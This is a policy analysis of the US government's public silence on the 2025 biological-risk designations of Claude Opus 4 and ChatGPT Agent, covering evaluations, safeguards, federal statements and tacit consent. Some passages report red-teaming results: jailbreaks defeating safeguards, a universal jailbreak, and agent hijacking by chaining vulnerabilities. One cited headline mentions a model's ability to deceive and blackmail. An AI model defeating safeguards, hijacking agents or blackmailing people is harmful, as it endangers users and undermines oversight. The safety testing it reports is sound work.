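# The US government's public silence on the 2025 biological-risk designations of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

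## What Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July. Both American artificial intelligence companies said their models might help a person without specialist training make a biological weapon. Each said it could not be certain of this and added stronger safeguards as a precaution. A designation is a company's decision to treat its own model as having reached, or possibly reached, a level of dangerous capability that the company defined in advance.

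The White House and federal agencies are not known to have referred to either designation in any on-the-record statement, publication or action. There are at least four possible explanations. Officials may have been content to let the companies govern themselves, dealt with the matter in private, neglected the risk under a policy that put economic opportunity first, or seen nothing in the announcements that needed a reply. How plausible each explanation is depends partly on what the companies claimed, and those claims would have seemed firmer to an official who read only the headlines than to one who read the technical reports.

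### The two voluntary policies

Both companies acted under rules they had written for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, dates back to September 2023, and the version in force when Opus 4 launched had taken effect eight days earlier, on 14 May. It ties safeguards to capabilities through a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level includes measures against misuse by the model's users and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until May 2025 all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2. The policy requires the stronger ASL-3 package when a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

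OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last revised on 15 April, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (including "anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the novice could have found with the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline. Critical is a much higher level and covers, for instance, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

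The two thresholds describe much the same person, someone with some scientific education but no specialist skill. Anthropic's wording covers both creating and deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. Anthropic also compared its models with the tools available in 2023, a higher baseline than OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold is therefore easier to cross on paper, but words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave so much to judgement that the difference may matter little in practice.

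The more important difference is the burden of proof. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipates a long period in which it cannot show that models are close to the threshold but also cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Anthropic can therefore designate a model ASL-3 because of uncertainty alone. OpenAI has no default this strict. It weighs test results together with everything else it knows about a model, and it begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding.

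Both companies make the final decision internally, and no one from government has a vote. At Anthropic, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, and a second team criticises the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without them.

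### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's designation of Claude Opus 4 was partly a trial run, planned before the test results came in. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed far enough below the threshold to remain under ASL-2 but had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that release, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start finding their faults.

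Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, describes the most direct test. Anthropic asked groups of eight to ten outsiders, hired through two contractors, to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon and gave them up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

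People without Claude Opus 4 scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 points, and people with it scored 63%, plus or minus 13. Anthropic put the uplift, the ratio of the two scores, at 2.53. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 and left at ASL-2, gave an uplift of 1.70, and the older Sonnet 3.7 gave 1.53.

Anthropic judged these figures against two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk at an acceptable level, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic described it as "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

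This seems odd at first, but the arithmetic partly explains it. Averages from groups of eight to ten people are imprecise, and a ratio with a small denominator changes a lot when the denominator changes slightly. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have produced an uplift of exactly 2.8. A control average of 12.6%, just inside the range Anthropic reported, would have produced 5, and one of 38%, the top of that range, about 1.7. A trial this small could not firmly place the model above or below 2.8. Under the policy, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was *sufficiently far* below the threshold, so a central estimate about a tenth under the acceptable limit was not enough.

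Some of Anthropic's other results were more worrying. With the biosecurity group SecureBio and others, it had built two long virology exercises in which a model works through many steps on its own. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as evidence that a model had not reached the threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first exercise, in the best of five attempts, and 72% on the second. Anthropic wrote that this raised its level of concern. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's bar of 27. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because human graders varied. No model completed an exercise on evading synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders they receive.

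Deloitte red-teamers with long experience in biosecurity spent three days probing the models for dangerous behaviour, and their findings were also mixed. They noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but it still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in the real world. Several outside partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. In the planning trial, scores more than doubled, but every participant made at least one critical mistake.

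Anthropic left open how far any of this carries over from paper to a laboratory. It called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, since a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and unwritten practical skill. It did not know how much that skill matters compared with theory, and had funded longer studies to find out. Its best estimate of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model. Anthropic also kept the details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging misuse, which is a fair reason, but it means outsiders cannot check why the marks are 2.8 and 5.

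Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, and it described the use of ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It ruled out only the next level up, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. In its public announcement, Anthropic added that it might remove or adjust the new protections if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

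The press presented the news more starkly. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) said the model was classified at Level 3 of a four-point scale, meaning "significantly higher risk", and did not mention in that line that Anthropic was unsure. Billy Perrigo's exclusive for TIME, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, opened with a warning from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that the newest models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. The word "might" is faithful to the system card, but the warning is much more alarming than a discussion of whether 2.53 is far enough from 2.8.

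### ChatGPT Agent

Eight weeks later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) announced that OpenAI would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, which it had not done for any earlier product. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm but had chosen a precautionary approach.

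OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High capability and that the new one was a little better. Each recent gain might look minor, the company argued, but enough of them would bring a model to the High threshold, so it was prudent to act before anyone could tell exactly when that happened.

The test results do fit the description of a small gain over o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model that spring. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT Agent scored no higher than earlier models, all of which, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored best of the models OpenAI compared, but still below the median PhD scientist's 42%. On a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain only by doing the work), all the models beat the 63% scored by a PhD expert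 at the 80th percentile, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

Eight members of SecureBio then tried the system without its safeguards. They placed it at roughly the level of o3, except on tasks that reward finding and combining many sources, where it did better. Their clearest result was on World-Class Biology, an extremely hard benchmark, where ChatGPT Agent answered four out of ten questions correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had picked those ten questions because they depend on searching the literature and because o3 usually gets them wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether ChatGPT Agent can do something o3 could not, but it overstates the overall gap between them. ChatGPT Agent failed, much as o3 did, on fifteen hard virology questions chosen in a similar way. It scored below o3 on two other small sets, apparently because it had begun to answer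 after one short burst of reasoning instead of its usual long searches.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the version without safeguards. They rated its success at the tasks they tried as about 7.7 out of 10 and its knowledge as close to a subject-matter expert's. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, who are somewhat more skilled than the novices described in OpenAI's threshold. The experts thought practical skill would remain an obstacle for less experienced people, and that the main danger would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, because the system still gave wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars.

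Only one of OpenAI's studies tested novices directly. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous agents, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT Agent as well. The average score on the first topic was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it; on the second, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results fell well short of one, but the study could have missed a modest effect. The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards in place, whereas Anthropic had removed them for its trial. The quizzes therefore measured how much a novice could get out of the safeguarded product rather than the capability of the underlying model, which is what the High threshold concerns. Because the two studies measured different things, these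 results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.53.

The day after ChatGPT Agent launched, Transformer's weekly AI policy briefing, *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, noted that it showed greater risk than before on some tests but performed much like o3 on others. In June, Stein-Perlman (2025) had argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that AI companies seldom explain why results that often look strong should count as signs of safety, and that they fail to draw out their models' full abilities. He was objecting to claims that models were safe enough, but the same problems make it hard to check a claim that a model may be dangerous.

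OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, had nearly the same scores as ChatGPT Agent. If those scores justified High safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, o3 was very likely close to needing them too, as OpenAI acknowledged with the phrase "on the cusp." The published results do not settle whether OpenAI acted late or acted early out of caution.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, spoke more strongly than the system card. He wrote on social media that "the risk is very real", according to Nolan's (2025) Fortune report, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* He argued that models could now do more than repeat what a search engine finds. But he too conceded that the company could not say "for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, a reservation that Fortune left out of its headline.

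### The safeguards, and who was not bound by them

Both companies used several layers of defence. Anthropic used separate AI models to monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content, at first only content about biological weapons. It paid researchers to report universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse dangerous requests and ran two automated monitors over all of its traffic. The first detects content about biology, and the second classifies whether that content is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the content it should have flagged. OpenAI also banned offending accounts, offered its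 own bounty for jailbreaks, and gave American and British government testers early access to the system. The testing firm FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours but still judged the product more resistant to biological misuse than comparable models.

In *Risky Business*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, Nikki Teran held up ChatGPT Agent's safeguards as an example to the industry. The publication Transformer also credited OpenAI but worried about other companies, because the public was relying on AI companies' goodwill for such precautions. A week before ChatGPT Agent came out, Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but without published results there was no designation for the government or anyone else to respond to.

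## What federal officials said in public, and what they left unsaid

A search covering 22 May to 31 December 2025 found no public response to the two designations from the White House or any federal agency. Officials did speak about AI and biological weapons during that period. The White House published a policy on the subject in July, President Trump raised it at the United Nations in September, and two days after his speech a Commerce Department agency publicised its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these statements mentioned that both companies had recently put stronger safeguards on a product because it might help a novice make a biological weapon.

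### What would count as a response

A public federal response means an on-the-record statement, publication or action by the White House or a federal agency that refers recognisably to a designation, for instance by naming the model and its possible biological danger. Statements by members of Congress, British officials or the companies do not count, even when they describe work that federal staff did.

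Many official dealings with the companies do not meet that second condition. In a public statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, listed several of his company's contacts with the administration. One was a deal with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to offer Claude to federal agencies for $1. Another was "a good conversation" with President Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. These dealings were public, but they had nothing to do with ASL-3.

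The companies had made specific claims about products that people were already using. Within a week of ChatGPT Agent's release, the government acknowledged that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, which would count as a response under a looser definition. But readers can't tell from such a general remark whether officials believed the companies' claims, had checked them or had even noticed them.

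The search covered the White House's main AI policy document, the president's UN speech, the Commerce Department's list of its AI testing publications, press coverage of the two launches, and most of the questioning at a Senate hearing in September. It did not cover White House press briefings, officials' social media posts, the hearing's last few questioners and written answers, or the websites of the Departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Energy and Defense. The finding is therefore strongest for the White House's published policy and the Commerce Department, and weakest for the other departments.

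A spokesperson may well have made an offhand remark about the designations, but a formal assessment by one of those departments would probably have attracted notice, because journalists and biosecurity specialists were following the subject. For example, when News From The States described how the government was addressing AI-related biological threats, it cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Trump administration's July policy document.

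### What the government had published in 2024

Officials already had a way to comment publicly on a particular model. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested two new models before release and then published some of the results. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

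NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model. On multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model did about as well as the three comparison models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics tools, which are programs for analysing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes passed those of the experts. In a separate test, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

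NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed on 18 December, thirteen days after OpenAI released o1. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. o1 generally matched the best comparison model, and bioinformatics tools again improved its scores, particularly on tasks related to DNA and protein sequencing.

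The two 2024 reports are a modest baseline. The biology questions concerned practical research tasks, the testers called their findings preliminary, and neither summary includes a judgment on whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. The British institute did not publish its own biology results in either case, so part of the testing stayed private even then. Both reports came out within a month under the previous administration, so they hardly establish a settled practice. However, the Trump administration kept them online, and NIST updated both pages in early 2025.

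Nothing similar appeared for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent. NIST's list of the centre's publications showed no report on either model as of December 2026. The entries just before September 2025 are an article about AI agents, draft guidelines and one of the joint reports from 2024. The American and British institutes next appear as joint testers in 2026.

A report in the 2024 style would have given outsiders a second set of results to compare with Anthropic's own, which were mixed, and shown that federal scientists had looked at Claude Opus 4. It would not have settled whether Anthropic was right to apply ASL-3, but it would have been difficult to write about the model's biological abilities without mentioning that decision, which had brought them into the news.

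### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared on 23 July, two months after Claude Opus 4 and six days after ChatGPT Agent. The day before, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) had summarised ChatGPT Agent's designation, without any reaction from Washington. Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Any comment from the administration on the designations would probably have come from one of them or their staff.

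Most of the plan concerns removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. Two short passages near the end discuss risks like those in the companies' announcements. In the first, the White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ..." in areas that include chemical and biological weapons. It recommended that CAISI lead tests for these risks with the companies and other agencies that have relevant expertise, and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers.

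The phrase "in the near future" is striking because Anthropic had said in May that it could not rule out such a risk in a model it was already selling. The White House also argued that American models should be tested because the United States leads in AI, so their risks are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This is a sensible reason, but under it a dangerous American model matters mainly as a source of information about future foreign ones, whereas the companies were worried about what their own customers might do.

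The second passage, headed "Invest in Biosecurity", begins with AI's "nearly limitless potential in biology" and then warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The White House's main remedy was screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It proposed requiring every institution that receives federal research money to buy from suppliers with robust screening, and wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also asked OSTP to help suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

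Hopkins explained why the data sharing matters in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A buyer can split a dangerous sequence into fragments, order them from different companies and join them afterwards, and no single supplier can currently see the whole order. She welcomed both measures, which her centre had recommended. She also urged CAISI to concentrate its tests on risks that could cause a pandemic, and pointed to published system cards to show how many biological tests the leading companies were already running. The White House did not connect CAISI's testing to those system cards. Neither her passage nor the White House's names Anthropic, OpenAI or any of their models.

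The plan can be read as a partial response to the designations, though it does not name them. Screening would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used, including models from companies that publish no safety tests. But the proposed rule covers institutions with federal research funding. Both designations concern novices with some scientific training, and a novice who paid privately and found a supplier with weak screening would fall outside the rule.

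The plan's timing also limits what can be inferred from its silence. An official document of this length takes months to draft and clear, so the White House could hardly have added a considered response to the ChatGPT Agent announcement, made six days earlier. This explanation is weaker for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had announced its decision two months before the plan. Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, had also told TIME's Perrigo that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID" with such a model's help, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible.

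The plan also treats publication differently for American and Chinese models. Under the plan, CAISI would study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". The recommendation to test frontier models for national security risks does not mention publication. CAISI could therefore have followed the plan by testing both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent for biological risks without telling the public.

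Specialists mostly approved of what the AI Action Plan included. On the day the White House released it, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the passage on testing frontier models was one his institute was particularly excited about. He added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

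### A question in the Senate

Kratsios had an opportunity to say more seven weeks later, on 10 September, when he testified about the plan before a Senate subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) contains the official transcript. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware noted that the plan prioritized biosecurity and asked how he would use the expertise of places like a biopharmaceutical manufacturing institute in her state.

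Kratsios replied that biosecurity was important and that the government had been thinking about it for a long time. He said several agencies had built up the capacity for "testing and evaluation around some of those issues and large language models". He then turned to what he considered more important, the "huge opportunity" to use AI for breakthroughs in the biosciences, and spoke about automated laboratories that could create new biological compounds.

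His answer is the most direct one found from a senior official in 2025, and it confirms that federal agencies could test language models for biological risks. He did not say which models they had tested or what they had found. The senator had not asked about any model, and an official asked about a manufacturing institute would naturally talk about opportunity, so it would be unfair to call this an evasion.

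None of the ten senators who questioned Kratsios before Senator Edward Markey's turn raised either designation, although OpenAI had announced eight weeks earlier that a version of ChatGPT might help a novice cause severe biological harm. The senators did discuss particular products. Senator Eric Schmitt said his staff had just asked ChatGPT whether God is real and whether COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, and he complained that it answered no to both. Senators Gary Peters and Jacky Rosen pressed Kratsios about antisemitic output from xAI's Grok.

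Kratsios cited an executive order requiring that models the government buys be "truth seeking and accurate". So the administration was willing to set expectations for what AI models produce, at least when it was the customer.

### President Trump at the United Nations

On 23 September, President Trump warned more strongly about biological weapons than his science adviser had, but he presented AI mainly as part of the solution. He told the UN General Assembly that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused the COVID-19 pandemic and that many countries were continuing "extremely risky research into bio weapons and manmade pathogens", according to CNN's rush transcript (2025). He announced that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

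The convention is a 1970s treaty that bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no system for checking that its members comply. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, published on The Trench, a website that specialises in chemical and biological disarmament, noted that Washington had opposed such a system for more than two decades and now seemed as if it might accept one. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the declaration unexpected. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the president gave no details and quickly went back to criticising migration.

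President Trump said in a general aside that AI "also can be dangerous", but he immediately added that people could put it to tremendous use. The biological threat in his speech came from foreign governments and laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI were concerned about individuals with modest training getting help from an American product. An AI system for checking whether countries obey a treaty would do little to address that threat.

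The index to the speech, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), includes artificial intelligence and the nonproliferation of chemical and biological weapons among its subjects. It lists politicians, diplomats and foreign leaders, but nobody from an AI company.

### The notice of 25 September

The closest any agency is known to have come to responding was a short notice two days after the UN speech. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre had worked with both companies to "identify security issues with their advanced AI systems" and improve the measurement of AI security. NIST credited the UK AI Security Institute as a partner and directed readers to posts on the companies' websites for details. The notice does not mention biology, ASL-3, High capability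 or the name of any model.

The notice came from the agency most likely to comment, only ten weeks after the second designation, and it concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. But it opens with the president's instruction, in the Action Plan, that CAISI should help protect American AI developers from security risks such as malicious hackers. The plan's request to test frontier models for national security risks is a separate recommendation in another chapter. NIST was therefore describing how it had helped protect the companies, not assessing whether their products endangered anyone else.

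The companies' posts were more detailed. As CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported, OpenAI described two previously unknown vulnerabilities found through its work with CAISI. Researchers could take over another user's agent about half the time by combining these vulnerabilities with a known method of hijacking AI agents. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a new universal jailbreak, serious enough that the company rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them.

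According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also wrote that its work with the two institutes had included studies of ChatGPT's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The company described testing with the British institute between May and August, aimed at preventing biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A reader who followed NIST's links would therefore have learned that a government body had tested the biological safeguards on one of the two designated products. But that body was British and the description was OpenAI's, so linking to the company's post is too little to count as a federal response to the designation.

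CAISI was still publishing evaluations of named models. The next item on NIST's list is an assessment of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2026, Representative Obernolte commended the centre for this "strong report" on DeepSeek's implications for national security (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*). CAISI therefore had the staff and permission to publish findings about a named developer's models in autumn 2025, but it published no comparable assessment of either American model.

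In October the White House publicly accused Anthropic of fearmongering, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had published an essay arguing that policymakers underestimated the dangers of AI. The dispute was over that essay and regulation, and Claude Opus 4's safeguards did not prompt it.

In 2026 a White House official told the Washington Post, in an email quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that the administration's "commitment to addressing AI and biological safety risks is clear and ongoing". As evidence, the official cited more than a year of policy work, including the AI Action Plan.

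## First explanation: the government was content to let companies govern themselves

No federal official appears to have explained the silence in public, but a case for it is easy to make. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own products, could not rule out a risk, added stronger safeguards before release and published long reports explaining why. They did this at their own expense and without instructions from Washington. On this view, the voluntary system worked, and a White House statement would only have caused alarm. It might also have made the companies less willing to publish next time.

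That last worry has some basis. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, reaching a higher threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this among the company's own justifications for rewriting the policy in 2026. Political trouble after each announcement would have given the company another reason not to make one.

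Someone making this case could also cite the post announcing version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In it, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards and that it had managed to apply the ASL-3 protections on its own and "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that now have such a framework.

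But the system worked only where companies chose to take part. An official who was satisfied with Anthropic's conduct would still have needed a view on developers that released a model without publishing any safety information, as xAI had done with Grok 4.

### The reporting duty that President Trump revoked

The law partly supports this explanation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until NIST issued guidance on red-team tests,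 companies had to include the results of any they had run on "lowering the barrier to entry" to biological weapons for non-state actors.

Anthropic's weapons-planning trial and OpenAI's study of novices both fit this description almost exactly. The interim duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It would therefore have applied to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent only if their developers had used that much computing power. The Commerce Department tried to make reporting permanent through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists as proposed but not finalised.

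President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 entries, between an order about COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one about sanctions in the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose concerns diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI. The list alone is poor evidence that anyone had weighed the value of reports on biological tests.

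A second order later that month is better evidence because it deals only with AI. In it, President Trump declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He told three senior advisers to look for any action under the Biden order that might obstruct this policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind such actions "as appropriate". According to CIO Dive, he considered the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

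By May 2025, this federal duty to report such results no longer bound Anthropic or OpenAI. Revoking the Biden order reduced what the government was entitled to know, but officials had always been free to stay silent, because the order's reporting provisions never required them to respond to the companies, publicly or privately. Since the administration itself had removed the duty, its absence is better read as a sign of what officials preferred than as an outside constraint on them.

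### A centre for voluntary testing

On 3 June, twelve days after the release of Claude Opus 4, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and pledged that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

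In the same statement, Lutnick promised that CAISI would ensure commercial AI systems met national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory but still read the announcement as confirming that the administration was committed to AI standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation.

CAISI's mandate was more concrete. According to a summary of the Commerce Department's announcement by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, the centre would be the industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also represent American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign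 governments.

Lutnick wanted the evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Ground News' *The Wiretap* reports that he told an audience in Washington that CAISI was a "place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards".

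The best evidence that officials were content with self-government is a cabinet member's statement less than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It described a system in which companies come forward voluntarily and the government helps them test. Officials who believed in such a system had little reason to publicly judge each precaution a company took.

Lutnick's word "demonstrable" could also account for the silence. The companies had not demonstrated a risk, only failed to rule one out, and the government could coherently wait for proof while they acted on suspicion. But Lutnick had given CAISI the job of looking for that proof. A danger that two leading developers could not exclude was an obvious candidate for evaluation, and biosecurity was one of only three examples he named. His statement helps explain why officials said nothing in the first weeks, but it explains less well why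 CAISI published no evaluation of either model in the rest of 2025.

### Whether silence can count as consent

Contentment would fit the administration's policy, but that does not establish that officials had accepted these two companies' judgements. Concluding that they had requires inferring something from the silence itself. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, asks what we may infer when other people say nothing. She argues that the central approach in philosophy idealises conversation and leaves out real conditions, especially for people who are systematically marginalised. The White House, by contrast, could disagree with an AI company and expect to be heard, so its silence should be somewhat easier to interpret than most people's.

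In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out specific conditions for tacit consent. He rejected the old claim that people consent to a government simply by living under it. His example of genuine tacit consent is a company board meeting where the chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. By staying silent, the members have agreed to the change and must attend on Tuesday.

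Simmons gave five conditions for silence to have this force. The federal government's silence meets two of them.

*The silent party knows that the situation calls for consent.* This condition fails. Officials very probably knew about the designations, which TIME, Axios, Semafor and Fortune had all reported, but that does not mean they knew someone was waiting for an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI were telling the public about products they had already decided to release, and in their published reports neither asked the government for permission or an opinion.

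*There is a definite and reasonable period for objections, and the silent party knows how to make them.* This condition is half met at best, because officials had several ways to object to a designation, from a press statement to a CAISI report, but nobody had opened a period for doing so. Federal agencies open such periods when they make rules, as the Commerce Department did when it requested comment on its 2024 reporting proposal.

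The condition that *it is clear when the time for objecting ends* also fails, because that time never ended. The companies kept their products on the market, and Anthropic itself called ASL-3 a provisional step. The government could therefore have objected at any time, and its silence at the end of December was no more final than it had been in June.

*Objecting is reasonably easy.* Simmons excludes a board whose members can dissent only by turning a perfect back handspring. This condition holds because the administration faced no such obstacle. In autumn 2025 CAISI published an assessment of DeepSeek's models, and the White House publicly attacked Anthropic over a different matter.

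*Objecting does not seriously harm the silent party.* Simmons imagines a chairman who is also the local magistrate and imprisons anyone who objects, so silence does not count as consent. Officials risked looking foolish after an attack if they played down Anthropic's warning, and frightening people about a product on general sale if they endorsed it. These are ordinary risks of public office, closer to another of Simmons's cases, in which board members are nervous about talking to the chairman. He did not think nervousness cancelled consent, so this condition holds as well.

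Simmons required all five conditions, so by his standard the government did not consent. Officials could have spoken easily and without serious consequences, which makes fear or incapacity a poor explanation of their silence. But nobody had asked the government a question, so it is difficult to say what its silence meant.

He waived the conditions only if the silent party confirms that it meant its silence as consent. No federal official is known to have confirmed this. The White House official who defended the administration's record on biological risk in 2026 cited its policy work, which is not the same as agreeing with Anthropic's or OpenAI's decision.

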